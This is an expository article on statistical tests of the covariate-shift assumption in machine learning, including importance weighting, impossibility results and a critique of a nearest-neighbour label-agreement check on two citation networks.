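# Checking the covariate-shift assumption: label-agreement tests, conditional-distribution tests and t-SNE plots

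## The covariate-shift assumption and the data needed to check it

A supervised machine-learning model learns from examples, each of which pairs an input $x$ (such as a patient's age and symptoms) with a label $y$ (the diagnosis). The population that supplies these labelled examples is the source, and the population on which people then use the model is the target. Under covariate shift, the two populations produce different inputs, or the same inputs in different proportions, but any given input has the same chance of each label in both. "Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) lists spam filtering, speaker identification and brain-computer interfaces among the applications in which researchers have assumed covariate shift.

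The covariate-shift assumption is attractive because it allows source labels to be reused in the target population, so nobody has to pay for new ones. Whether labels mean the same thing in both populations is a factual question, but it is hard to answer because the people who most want to know usually have no target labels.

### What can change between source and target

For the source, $p_s(x)$ is the probability of the input $x$ (or its density, if $x$ is continuous), and $p_s(y|x)$ is the probability of the label $y$ given that input. Their product is the joint distribution $p_s(x,y)$. The subscript $t$ replaces $s$ for the target.

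Covariate shift means that $p_s(x) \neq p_t(x)$ while $p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|x)$. Suppose a hospital with mostly young patients trains a diagnostic model, and a hospital with mostly old patients adopts it. The assumption holds if a 70-year-old with chest pain has the same chance of heart disease at both hospitals, and likewise for every other combination of age and symptoms. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) gives differences between hospitals as a typical setting.

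Conditional shift, also called concept shift or Y|X-shift, means that $p_s(y|x) \neq p_t(y|x)$ for at least some inputs. For example, a newsletter about mortgage rates is spam to a student but useful to a mortgage broker, so a filter trained on the student's inbox would mislabel it in the broker's, even if the two receive identical mail.

Label shift means that the proportions of the labels change while $p(x|y)$, the distribution of inputs within each label, stays the same. For example, more people have flu in January than in June, but its symptoms are the same. Label shift normally changes $p(y|x)$ too, since a cough is more likely to be flu in January, so it is usually a special case of conditional shift. According to *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), the covariate-shift assumption suits problems where the features cause the label, and the label-shift assumption suits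 problems where the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms.

Covariate shift also has an equivalent form that statisticians often find handier. Let $D$ record which domain a case came from. Then the assumption is

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp D \mid X,$$

that is, the label and the domain are independent given the input. Someone who already knows the patient's age and symptoms learns nothing more about the diagnosis from hearing which hospital it was. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, use this equivalence to turn tests of conditional independence into tests of covariate shift. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) has the same condition with a different indicator, one that marks whether a case has a label or not.

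The form with $D$ shows that the assumption depends on what $x$ includes. If we drop age from the hospital records and keep only the symptoms, the hospital with older patients will show more heart disease per case of chest pain, so an assumption that held for age and symptoms together fails for symptoms alone. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, make this point for any representation $z = f(x)$, the features a model computes from an input. The probability of a label given $z$ is an average of $p(y|x)$ over all the inputs that map to $z$, and the weights differ between the two domains. Unless $f$ is invertible, having the same $p(y|x)$ in both domains does not guarantee the same $p(y|z)$.

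### Overlap

The two conditionals can be compared only at inputs that both domains produce, a region called the overlap. If the source hospital never admitted children, $p_s(y|x)$ is undefined for a child. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, point out that asking whether the conditionals agree is trivial there, because anyone may define the missing one however they like. They therefore require that neither domain produce inputs that are impossible in the other. Johansson and colleagues need this in one direction only. They say the source has $\epsilon$-overlap with the target if $p_s(x) \geq \epsilon > 0$ at every input that the target can produce.

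Without overlap between the source and target inputs, the covariate-shift assumption can hold and still be no help in predicting target labels. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, the inputs are points on a square centred on zero, and in both domains the label is 1 exactly when the vertical coordinate is positive. Source points fall only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points only in the other two. In the source, "above centre" and "left of centre" both predict the label perfectly, so the source labels give no reason to prefer either rule. In the target, the "above" rule is always right and the "left" rule is always wrong. Overlap also becomes less likely as the number of input variables grows, which is a problem for images and text.

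### Why anyone wants the assumption: importance weighting

The derivation takes two lines. Any joint distribution factorises into inputs and labels given inputs, so

$$p_t(x,y) = p_t(x)\,p_t(y|x) = p_t(x)\,p_s(y|x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,p_s(x,y).$$

The middle step is the covariate-shift assumption, and the last one multiplies and divides by $p_s(x)$, which needs overlap. The factor $w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ is the density ratio. It involves inputs only, so unlabelled target data are enough to estimate it. It follows that for any quantity $g(x,y)$, such as a model's error on a case,

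$$\mathbb{E}_t[g(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_s[w(x)\,g(x,y)].$$

An average over the target equals a weighted average over the source. This is importance weighting.

An invented example shows how the weighting works. The source hospital's patients are 80% young and 20% old, and a model is wrong on 5% of the young and 20% of the old, or 8% overall. The target hospital's patients are 30% young and 70% old. The weights are therefore 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for the young and 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 for the old, which gives a weighted error of 15.5%. This estimate requires no diagnoses from the target hospital. But if the same symptoms come from different diseases in old patients there than in old patients at the source hospital, the calculation still gives 15.5%, with no sign that anything is wrong.

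The usual reference for the method is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira connects the idea to earlier work in survey sampling, where statisticians correct for groups they have sampled too often or too rarely. The paper's contribution was to weight each observation's log-likelihood when fitting a model, and to work out when this helps. In large samples, it helps when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth. For example, when a straight line is fitted to a curve, the best line depends on where along the curve the data lie, so it makes sense to give more weight to the part where the target data lie. If the model can represent the truth, unweighted fitting is asymptotically optimal and the weights only add noise.

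The noise can be considerable. In the hospital example, 20% of the source patients carry 70% of the total weight, and real density ratios can be far larger than the 3.5 in that example. Zhang and colleagues describe how a few observations with large ratios dominate the fit and inflate its variance. They build on a remedy that raises the weights to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction), but they average over several powers instead of choosing one. More recently, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a paper on evaluating models before deployment, also assumes covariate shift, together with a bounded likelihood ratio, to identify a model's target error without target labels.

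### Two targets that look the same

Unlabelled target data cannot reveal whether the covariate-shift assumption holds. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows why with a pair of examples, presented below with their free parameter set to 0.1.

Source inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The label is 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 everywhere else. Target inputs spread evenly over the top tenth, from 0.9 to 1. Now take two possible targets:

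- In target A every input has the label 1. The source has the label 1 there too, so covariate shift holds.
- In target B every input has the label 0. The conditional has flipped at every single point that the target produces.

Both targets have the same $p_t(x)$, so labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs have the same distribution whether the target is A or B, however many are collected. Any test for covariate shift that uses only these data therefore raises an alarm equally often for A and B. If it raises a false alarm 5% of the time for A, it detects the complete reversal in B 5% of the time, which is no better than raising an alarm at random at that rate.

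Getting this wrong can cause large errors. Ben-David and colleagues consider models that predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Ordinary fitting on the source puts the cut-off at 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth. Importance weighting uses only the top tenth, where every label is 1, and so moves the cut-off to 1. With plenty of data, the weighted model's error on target A goes to 0 and the unweighted model's error goes to 100%. On target B, these errors are reversed. The data available beforehand are identical for both targets.

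*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that exact knowledge of $p_s(x,y)$ and $p_t(x)$ is enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy if and only if the assumptions made about the shift identify a single $p_t(y|x)$. Covariate shift with overlap identifies one, and so does label shift, but the two are generally different.

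A made-up clinic shows how covariate shift and label shift can give different answers from the same data. In the source, half the patients are ill, 80% of the ill cough, and 20% of the well cough, so 80% of coughers and 20% of non-coughers are ill. In the target, we know only that 68% of patients cough. Under covariate shift, the share of ill patients there is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2, or about 61%. Under label shift it is 80%, the only prevalence that produces 68% coughers. A classifier that labels everyone ill is therefore wrong about 39% of the time under covariate shift and 20% under label shift. Garg and colleagues construct the same conflict with two bell curves and state that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier. That is slightly too strong, because the rule "coughers are ill" has a 20% error under both assumptions here, and a cut-off midway between two equally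 common bell curves behaves the same way. But the argument needs only one classifier whose error differs between the two assumptions.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David and colleagues proved results about learning that are in one respect more negative than the A-and-B example, because they apply even when the learner can assume covariate shift. The simplest construction puts source inputs on the odd multiples of some small number and target inputs on the even multiples. All source labels are 0, and the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. The domains share no points, so covariate shift holds in both cases, and the inputs interleave so finely that the standard distance between the two input distributions is arbitrarily small. Any predictor's errors on the two candidate targets add up to 1.

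From this they prove that covariate shift and similar input distributions are not enough for learning. For every algorithm and every pair of sample sizes, there is a labelling consistent with covariate shift on which the algorithm has an error of at least one half with probability at least one half. A companion theorem gives the same conclusion when the assumption of similar input distributions is replaced by the assumption that a single predictor does well on both domains. Both results apply to any algorithm that has no labelled target examples.

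The construction removes overlap between source and target, and importance weighting does work with overlap and enough data. But the paper notes that putting a tiny amount of source probability on the missing points formally restores overlap without solving the problem, because a sample of realistic size will almost never include those points. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, later found that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate, the number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

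### Detectors of input change answer another question

Many monitoring tools raise an alarm when new data stop resembling the training data, but this does not show whether the covariate-shift assumption holds. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared a range of such detectors on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), with between 10 and 10,000 target examples. Each detector first compresses the images and then tests whether the compressed source and target images have the same distribution. The best performer used the outputs of a classifier trained on labeled source data.

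That last detector doesn't measure anything about the target labels. A classifier's output is a function of $x$, so its distribution depends on $p_t(x)$ and nothing else about the target, and it is identical for targets A and B above. An alarm means that the inputs have changed, which is expected under covariate shift. If there is no alarm, every label could still have flipped.

Rabanser and colleagues state that they cannot compute target error without labels. To judge whether a detected shift is harmful, they suggest training a second classifier to tell source from target, then labelling the examples it most confidently assigns to the target. This is a sensible way to look for harmful shifts, but those examples are close to the worst choice for checking covariate shift, because they are the inputs where the source has the least data to compare with.

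### How many target labels there are

Kouw and Loog (2019) state in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* that checking whether the conditional distributions agree requires labelled data from each domain. The available checks therefore depend on which of three positions the checker is in.

Checking the covariate-shift assumption requires target labels. Without them, the assumption can still be reasonable, but the reasons have to come from knowledge of the subject, for instance that the same laboratory test defines the disease at both hospitals.

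A small labelled target sample makes it possible to test the covariate-shift assumption. Hu and Lei designed their test for this situation, and it allows the target sample to be much smaller than the source sample. Someone who only wants to evaluate one finished model should probably measure its error on the target labels instead. The test is useful for deciding whether a large, cheap set of source labels is fit for training or reweighting when 200 target labels are too few to train on.

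In a benchmark, researchers have all the target labels, hide them while an algorithm adapts to the target, and then use them for scoring. With thousands of labels from both the source and the target, they can also check whether the covariate-shift assumption held. This can show whether that pair of datasets is a fair test of methods that assume covariate shift, but not whether the next, unlabelled target will also satisfy the assumption.

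### Tests and neighbours

A formal check starts by assuming a null hypothesis, here that $p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|x)$ throughout the overlap. It then computes one number from the two samples and rejects the null hypothesis when that number is more extreme than chance would usually produce if the hypothesis were true.

The false-alarm rate, or type I error rate, is the probability that the test rejects when the null hypothesis is true. The analyst fixes it in advance, commonly at 5%. Power is the probability that the test rejects when the null hypothesis is false. The analyst can't fix power in the same way, because it depends on the sample size and on how large the difference is and where it lies. Suppose 10% of a group of patients are ill in the source and 20% in the target. A test that examines 20 target patients from the group and rejects if 5 or more are ill has a false-alarm rate of about 4%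 and a power of only 37%, so it misses the doubled disease rate nearly two times in three. With 200 patients, a comparable test almost never misses it. Passing the test with a small sample is therefore weak evidence for the covariate-shift assumption. Hu and Lei accordingly write that without a rejection, methods that assume covariate shift "may be plausible".

The remaining difficulty is that $p(y|x)$ is a probability at a single input, and with rich inputs no two cases are exactly alike. Ben-David and colleagues remark that when the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, any labels are consistent with covariate shift. The simplest way around this is nearest-neighbour estimation, which estimates $p(y|x)$ at some $x$ by counting the labels of the $k$ most similar labelled cases. Counting separately among source cases and target cases gives two estimates that can be compared. A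 published check on a pair of citation networks works this way.

The method uses the labels of nearby inputs, so it assumes that $p(y|x)$ changes gradually with $x$ and that its measure of similarity is relevant to the label. Some such assumption is unavoidable for continuous inputs, since Lee and colleagues prove that without one, no valid test has useful power, even with fully labelled samples. With $k = 5$ neighbours and a true probability of 70% for the more common label, the majority label among the neighbours is wrong about one time in six. A larger $k$ reduces this error but includes inputs farther from $x$, whose labels may really differ.

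## Comparing nearest-neighbour labels in two citation networks

Tai, Zou and Wang (2026) applied a nearest-neighbour check to two citation networks in *Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency*. A citation network is a graph whose nodes are academic papers and whose links join each paper to those it cites. Their method trains a topic classifier on one network for use on another whose papers have no topic labels.

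They need the covariate-shift assumption as a premise for a theorem about two conditionals. One is the probability of a topic given the words in a paper's own title. The other also takes into account the titles of the papers linked to it. According to the theorem, if the title-only conditional is the same in both networks and the conditional with linked titles differs, then the words of different papers cannot be statistically independent. (The proof also needs a paper's topic to be independent of the linked papers' words, given its own. Independent titles do not guarantee this, since a topic could depend on whether two linked titles share a word.)

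The check uses only the words in each paper's title. *Revisiting, Benchmarking and Understanding Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation* (2024) defines covariate shift with the whole graph as the input, including links. A stable $p(y|x)$ for title words would not establish covariate shift in this sense, just as a stable conditional distribution given age and symptoms does not guarantee one given symptoms alone.

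### The two networks

The source network is Citationv1, with 8,935 papers, and the target is DBLPv7, with 5,484. In *Network Together*, Shen and colleagues (2019) built both from ArnetMiner's collections of publication records. The Citationv1 papers originally came from Microsoft Academic Graph and the DBLPv7 papers from DBLP, a computer science bibliography.

Each input $x$ is a bag of words, a list of numbers recording which words a paper's title contains but not their order. The list has 6,775 entries because the vocabulary also covers a third network, ACMv9. Citationv1 uses 5,379 of these words and DBLPv7 uses 4,412, so the two share at least 3,016 words, and at least 967 of Citationv1's words never occur in DBLPv7.

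There are five topics, which *Graph Transfer Learning via Adversarial Domain Adaptation with Graph Convolution* (2019) lists as databases, artificial intelligence, computer vision, information security and networking. *Network Together* gives their shares by number only:

| Topic | Citationv1 (%) | DBLPv7 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.32 | 21.66 |
| 2 | 26.02 | 32.97 |
| 3 | 23.92 | 23.83 |
| 4 | 7.88 | 6.05 |
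| 5 | 18.72 | 15.75 |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because a paper can have several topics. Tai and colleagues describe each paper as having one topic and do not explain how they handled papers with more than one. This can hardly matter, because if every paper has at least one topic, no more than 2% of the Citationv1 papers have a second.

Tai and colleagues expect $p(y|x)$ to be stable because the inputs are sparse word lists, and they write that the covariate-shift assumption "naturally holds" for these networks. This is plausible for technical terms, since a title containing "intrusion" and "firewall" suggests information security whichever bibliography lists the paper. It is less convincing for words like "key", which could refer to a database or to encryption, or "network", which could mean a neural network or a computer network. The more likely topic for these words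 depends on which other papers the bibliography includes.

The topic shares indicate roughly how large this effect is. Suppose that each topic uses the same vocabulary in both networks, which is label shift. A title that is equally likely to belong to topic 1 or topic 2 in Citationv1, and to no other, then has a 60% chance of belonging to topic 2 in DBLPv7, where topic 2 is more common. So words keeping their meaning does not by itself imply covariate shift. If "meaning" refers to how each topic uses words, it implies label shift.

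### The procedure and the result

The check has four steps:

1. Take the word list $x$ of one paper, from either network.
2. Find the 128 papers in Citationv1 whose word lists are nearest to $x$, and let a majority vote of their topics decide $y_s$.
3. Do the same with the 128 nearest papers in DBLPv7 to get $y_t$.
4. Repeat this for every paper in both networks, and compute the share of papers for which $y_s = y_t$.

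That share, the label agreement, was about 0.70. The votes matched for roughly 10,100 of the 14,419 papers in the two networks and differed for about 4,300. When Tai and colleagues randomly shuffled the DBLPv7 labels, which breaks any link between words and topics in that network, agreement fell to about 0.22. They say the gap "highlights the presence of covariate shift even in the raw node feature space" and support this with t-SNE plots.

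The calculation is symmetric in the two networks, so the result applies to adaptation in either direction between Citationv1 and DBLPv7. But 62% of the inputs come from Citationv1, and the appendix does not give separate figures for the two networks, so agreement could be well above 0.70 on one network's papers and below it on the other's. The appendix also gives no agreement figure for the other pairs of networks in the paper's experiments.

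The check uses the topics of all the DBLPv7 papers, which are available only because this is a benchmark. The adaptation method does not use them.

### Details missing from the appendix

The appendix does not specify the distance used to rank the neighbours. With sparse word lists, this choice can change which titles count as neighbours. Suppose each entry is 1 if the title contains the word and 0 if not, and that $x$ has eight words. An eight-word title that shares three of them and a two-word title that shares none both differ from $x$ in ten entries, so Euclidean (straight-line) distance puts them equally far from $x$. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists, gives 0.375 for the title with three shared words and 0 for the other. Euclidean distance therefore tends to favour short titles, regardless of topic.

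The example also shows how easily ties arise. Differing entries are counted in whole numbers, so many papers may tie for 128th place, and the appendix does not say which of them get a vote. Topics can tie as well. If the program always breaks these ties in favour of the lowest-numbered topic, agreement between the two networks rises a little. With five topics, "majority" presumably means the most common topic, which can win outright with as few as 27 of the 128 votes.

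It is also unclear whether a paper counts as its own neighbour. This makes little difference with 128 votes, but it would be decisive with one, because a paper that counted as its own neighbour would always receive its own label as the vote from its own network.

The appendix gives no error bars and does not specify whether 0.22 comes from one shuffle or is an average over many. If the 14,419 comparisons were independent, the standard error of the 0.70 would be about 0.004. They are far from independent, because each DBLPv7 paper's label counts in the vote for about 337 inputs on average. Repeating the calculation on random subsets of the papers would give a better estimate of the uncertainty.

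### Shared papers and the origin of the topics

Both networks cover computer science, so they may well share some papers. It is hard to tell whether they do, partly because published accounts of the data disagree about dates. *Graph Transfer Learning via Adversarial Domain Adaptation with Graph Convolution* dates the DBLPv7 papers to between 2004 and 2008 and the Citationv1 papers to before 2008. *Towards Unsupervised Open-Set Graph Domain Adaptation via Dual Reprogramming* (2025) gives nearly the same periods. On these dates, the networks could share many papers.

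*Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) instead dates the papers from Microsoft Academic Graph to after 2010, which would rule out any overlap with DBLPv7. But it dates the ACM papers to before 2008. Since the 2019 paper has ACM after 2010 and Citationv1 before 2008, someone has probably swapped the two date ranges.

Other researchers have taken more care over duplicates. *Towards Automatic Evolution Tree Generation from Citation Graphs* (2026) finds that no two of its 11 domains share more than three papers. *Bridging Source and Target Domains via Link Prediction for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes larger ACM and DBLP networks built from different publication years to avoid repeating papers from the smaller versions. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports 161 duplicates (4.8%) within Citeseer, a widely used citation network.

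Counting the papers that appear in both Citationv1 and DBLPv7 would require matching them indirectly. Shen, Dai and colleagues released the data with the code for *Adversarial Deep Network Embedding for Cross-network Node Classification* (2020), and they describe three tables per network: links, attributes and labels. They mention no titles or paper identifiers. One could look for identical word lists in the two networks, although different papers may have the same few title words.

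A few shared papers would barely affect a vote among 128 neighbours, but if half of the neighbours were the same papers, the two votes would be nearly the same vote. Agreement between the two networks' labels for the shared papers would be excellent evidence for a stable $p(y|x)$ if two groups of people had assigned the labels independently, but it would be no evidence if both networks took their topics from one list.

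*Network Together* does not explain how the papers got their topics, which also matters for the papers that are not shared. If the same rule assigned topics in both networks by looking for certain words in titles, $p(y|x)$ would be the same in both by construction. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* reports that at least 61.8% of the papers in Citeseer contain the name of their label in the title or abstract. If the two networks were labelled by different rules, some of the 30% disagreement could come from the rules rather than from how researchers write titles.

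### What a majority vote discards

A vote keeps the name of the winning topic and throws away the margin. At a given input, let $q_s(c)$ be the probability that topic $c$ wins the vote in the source, and $q_t(c)$ the probability that it wins in the target. If the neighbours' labels are independent draws, the expected agreement at that input is

$$\sum_c q_s(c)\,q_t(c).$$

$p(y|x)$ affects agreement only through each topic's chance of winning the neighbour vote. Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, with $k = 128$ neighbours and ties broken by a coin toss. If $p(1|x) = 0.6$ in both domains, label 1 wins each vote with probability 0.989, so the votes agree with probability $0.989^2 + 0.011^2$, or about 0.98.

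Now let $p(1|x)$ be 0.95 in the source and leave it at 0.6 in the target. Label 1 is almost always the majority label in the source, so the agreement is the probability that it is also the majority label in the target, about 0.99. The pair whose conditionals differ scores higher than the pair whose conditionals are identical, because the less likely label is less often in the majority by chance when $p(1|x)$ is 0.95 than when it is 0.6.

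A change from 0.6 to 0.95 is large, since it cuts the share of cases with label 0 from 40% to 5%. With 128 neighbours in each domain, the gap between the two estimated shares would be about 0.35, more than seven times its standard error. Comparing the shares, instead of only the most common label in each domain, would therefore reveal the change.

Near a tie, a vote has the opposite fault. If $p(1|x)$ is 0.52 in one domain and 0.48 in the other, which is a trivial difference for most purposes, the votes agree only 44% of the time. If it is 0.52 in both, they agree 56% of the time. With two labels, identical conditionals can therefore give agreement rates anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on how close the votes are to a tie.

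This makes the 0.70 agreement hard to interpret. It could arise from identical conditionals if many titles are near a tie between topics, which is plausible because the three largest topics in Citationv1 are within about two percentage points of each other. It could also arise if $p(y|x)$ differed at nearly every input but the leading topic usually stayed the same. A vote is good at detecting reversals. If a label has probability 0.6 in one domain and 0.4 in the other, agreement is only 2%. The 0.70 is therefore some evidence that such reversals are not typical here, but much weaker evidence that the probabilities are equal.

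### Smoothing bias

So far the examples have assumed that all 128 neighbours have the same $p(y|x)$ as the input itself. In reality they are at some distance from it, and the vote reflects an average over the region they occupy. Write $B_r(x)$ for the ball around $x$ that is just large enough to hold $k$ papers from domain $r$, where $r$ is $s$ or $t$. The share of label $y$ among the neighbours then estimates approximately

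$$\frac{\int_{B_r(x)} p_r(y|x')\,p_r(x')\,dx'}{\int_{B_r(x)} p_r(x')\,dx'}.$$

Even if $p_s(y|x') = p_t(y|x')$ everywhere, this expression still depends on the domain, because the ball is wider where the domain has fewer papers and the average gives more weight to the parts of the ball where the domain has more papers. The difference between this average and $p_r(y|x)$ is smoothing bias.

A wide neighbourhood can make the votes in two networks disagree even when both networks label papers on a topic the same way. As an invented example, suppose titles about digital watermarking nearly always have the topic security in both networks, while the papers around them are mostly about computer vision. Citationv1 has 150 watermarking papers and DBLPv7 has 40. In Citationv1, all 128 neighbours of a watermarking title are watermarking papers, so the majority label is security. In DBLPv7, only 40 of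 the neighbours are watermarking papers and the other 88 are mostly computer vision papers, so the majority label is computer vision.

The bias can be calculated for a single input variable $x$ between 0 and 1. Let $p(1|x) = x$ in both domains, so that covariate shift holds exactly. The source has density $2(1-x)$, with most cases below 0.5, and the target has density $2x$, with most cases above 0.5. Each domain has 213 cases. At $x = 0.5$, the nearest 128 cases in either domain lie between about 0.2 and 0.8. The average of $p(1|x)$ over that range is 0.44 in the source and 0.56 in the target. The majority label is therefore usually 0 in the source and 1 in the target, and the two agree only about 16% of the time. Without the bias, both averages would be 0.5 and the majority labels would agree half the time.

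With ten times as many cases in each domain, the neighbourhoods shrink to the range 0.47 to 0.53, and the bias nearly disappears. The bias also has little effect at inputs where one label is much more likely than the others, such as $x = 0.9$.

Smoothing can also hide a real change. Suppose each network has only 40 watermarking papers, which are labelled security in one and databases in the other. If the surrounding computer vision papers outnumber them in both networks, the vote gives computer vision both times and the check records agreement. Rare topics are the most likely to be affected. Topic 4 has only about 330 papers in DBLPv7, so filling a neighbourhood of 128 would take more than a third of them.

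### The choice of k and the number of dimensions

A larger $k$ makes each vote less noisy and each neighbourhood wider. The noise alone has a big effect on agreement. Using the two pairs of conditionals from before, and ignoring smoothing bias, the expected agreement is:

| Neighbours $k$ | $p(1\|x)$ = 0.6 in both domains | 0.95 in one, 0.6 in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
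| 25 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 128 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

When the conditionals are identical, agreement ranges from 0.52 to 0.98 depending on $k$, so an agreement figure means little unless $k$ is given. The pair with changed conditionals has higher agreement in every row, so no choice of $k$ fixes the fault in the majority vote.

How much a large $k$ widens the neighbourhood depends on the number of input variables, or dimensions, $d$. If $n$ points are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that holds $k$ of them has a volume of about $k/n$ and therefore a side of about $(k/n)^{1/d}$. For 128 of the 5,484 papers in DBLPv7, the side would be 0.15 in two dimensions and 0.93 in fifty, which is nearly the whole range of every variable. Using a single neighbour in fifty dimensions only shortens the side to 0.84.

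The same quantity appears in the theory of nearest-neighbour label sampling. Portier, Truquet and Yamane (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, study a method that assumes covariate shift and gives each unlabelled target input the label of one of its $k$ nearest source cases, picked at random. They use the labels to estimate an average over the target, such as a model's error rate. With $n$ source cases and $m$ target cases, they prove that the error of this estimate is of order

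$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The first term comes from smoothing bias and the other two from noise. Since $k$ appears only in the bias, the best choice is $k = 1$. Although a single label is a very poor estimate of $p(y|x)$ at any one input, this choice works because the errors at different inputs largely cancel in the average.

The agreement check cannot benefit from this because it takes a vote at each input before averaging, so errors in the votes do not cancel. When the conditionals are equal and one label is clearly the most likely, a vote for a different label in one domain turns a match into a mismatch, and no error at another input offsets it. The check therefore depends on the accuracy of the estimate at each input, where, as Portier and colleagues note, the noise is of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, so $k$ has to grow with the sample size.

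Setting $(k/n)^{1/d}$ equal to $1/\sqrt{k}$ gives $k = n^{2/(d+2)}$ as a rough compromise between bias and noise. For the 5,484 DBLPv7 papers, that is about 310 neighbours in one dimension, 74 in two and 4 in ten. The formula leaves out constants, so these are only orders of magnitude. In ten dimensions, the bias and noise terms are both still around 0.5, which is too large for estimating a probability. If the neighbourhood is wide for any $k$, a large $k$ at least reduces the noise, so 128 is a defensible choice.

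The result for $k = 1$ could also help with a different check. One could give each DBLPv7 paper the topic of its nearest Citationv1 paper, then compare the predicted number of security papers with the actual number, either overall or among titles that contain a certain word. A clear gap would point to conditional shift or smoothing bias. Noise in individual labels would mostly cancel because this check compares averages.

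When there are many dimensions, a majority vote among neighbours improves slowly as data is added. Such a vote is a classifier, and *Choice of neighbor order in nearest-neighbor classification* (2008) shows that, for smooth distributions, the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest possible error typically shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. Halving this excess takes 4 times as much data in four dimensions and 32 times as much in sixteen.

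Neither theory fits the citation data exactly. Portier and colleagues assume continuous inputs whose density never gets close to zero within their range, and title words meet neither condition. Setting $d$ to 6,775, the number of attributes, would also overstate the difficulty, because certain words often occur together and the titles probably vary in far fewer independent ways. Nobody knows the right value of $d$ for these titles.

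Using the same $k$ in both networks is a further simplification. *Local nearest neighbour classification with applications to semi-supervised learning* (2017) varies $k$ with the density of the data around each input to balance bias against noise locally. Where $p_s(x)$ and $p_t(x)$ differ, this approach would generally use different numbers of neighbours in the source and the target at the same $x$.

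The practical remedy is to repeat the check for several values of $k$ and see how the agreement changes. Tai and colleagues report only $k = 128$. High agreement at a very large $k$ would not be reassuring, because topic 2 is the most common topic in both networks. If the neighbours included every paper in each network, the most common label would always be topic 2 and agreement would be exactly 1, regardless of the titles.

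## What shuffled labels rule out, and the baselines that are missing

An agreement of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Tai and colleagues shuffled the DBLPv7 labels and got an agreement of 0.22, which is how often the two networks' votes match when titles carry no information about topics in DBLPv7. Nobody has reported how often the votes would match if covariate shift held, which is the more useful baseline.

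### The hypothesis behind the shuffle

Shuffling keeps every title and the number of papers on each topic, but reassigns the topics at random. Afterwards, a title containing "firewall" is no more likely to be labeled security than any other title, so $p_t(y|x) = p_t(y)$ for every $x$. The 0.22 represents this null hypothesis.

Shuffled labels have long been used to test classifiers. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, use them to test whether a classifier has learned any real class structure. Their second test shuffles the features within each class, and its null hypothesis is about dependence between features. The hypothesis therefore depends on which relationships the shuffle breaks. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the label-shuffling test can give low p-values even when the structure in the data is weak.

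The same warning applies to label agreement. If the votes always matched on 10% of the inputs and only by chance on the rest, agreement would be about 0.30, still clearly above the 0.22 from shuffled labels. Agreement above the shuffled level therefore shows that the two conditional distributions are related, but not that they are equal, as covariate shift requires.

An invented example shows how much those two claims can differ. There are two labels, and in the source label 1 has probability 0.9 on half of the inputs and 0.1 on the other half. The target has the same probabilities on 70% of the inputs, spread evenly over both halves, and the reverse on the other 30%. If all 128 neighbours share the input's probabilities, the winning label is practically always the more likely one. The votes then match on the 70% and differ on the 30%, so agreement is 0.70, and shuffling the target labels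 lowers it to about 0.50. With five equally common topics, and a different most likely topic on 30% of the inputs, agreement would be 0.70 before shuffling and 0.20 after, almost the same as for the citation networks.

Yet the covariate-shift assumption is badly wrong here. A model that always picks the more likely source label mislabels 10% of source cases and, if the inputs are equally common in both domains, 34% of target cases. Nothing in particular suggests that DBLPv7 is like this, since near ties between topics could also produce 0.70. But the shuffled baseline is about the same in both cases.

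### Chance agreement

Let $a_c$ be the share of inputs for which the source vote goes to class $c$, and $b_c$ the share for which the target vote does. If the two votes are unrelated, both go to class $c$ with probability $a_c b_c$, so the expected agreement is

$$\sum_c a_c\,b_c.$$

If the votes followed the topic shares of the two citation networks (rescaled to add up to 100%), chance agreement would be 0.23. With chance agreement at 0.22, the votes would reach an agreement of 0.70 if they always matched on 62% of the inputs and were unrelated on the other 38%. Statisticians call that 62% Cohen's kappa.

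The 0.23 is close to the reported 0.22, but this is partly luck, because Tai and colleagues shuffled the labels rather than the votes. Shuffling the votes would leave $b_c$ unchanged. Shuffling the labels first turns every neighbourhood into a random sample of 128 DBLPv7 labels, and the vote then usually goes to the most common label. Topic 2 has about 33% of the labels and the next most common topic about 24%, so topic 2 wins nearly nine votes in ten. The shuffled baseline is therefore roughly the share of inputs that the Citationv1 vote assigns to topic 2. If the Citationv1 votes followed that network's topic shares, the baseline would be about 0.25.

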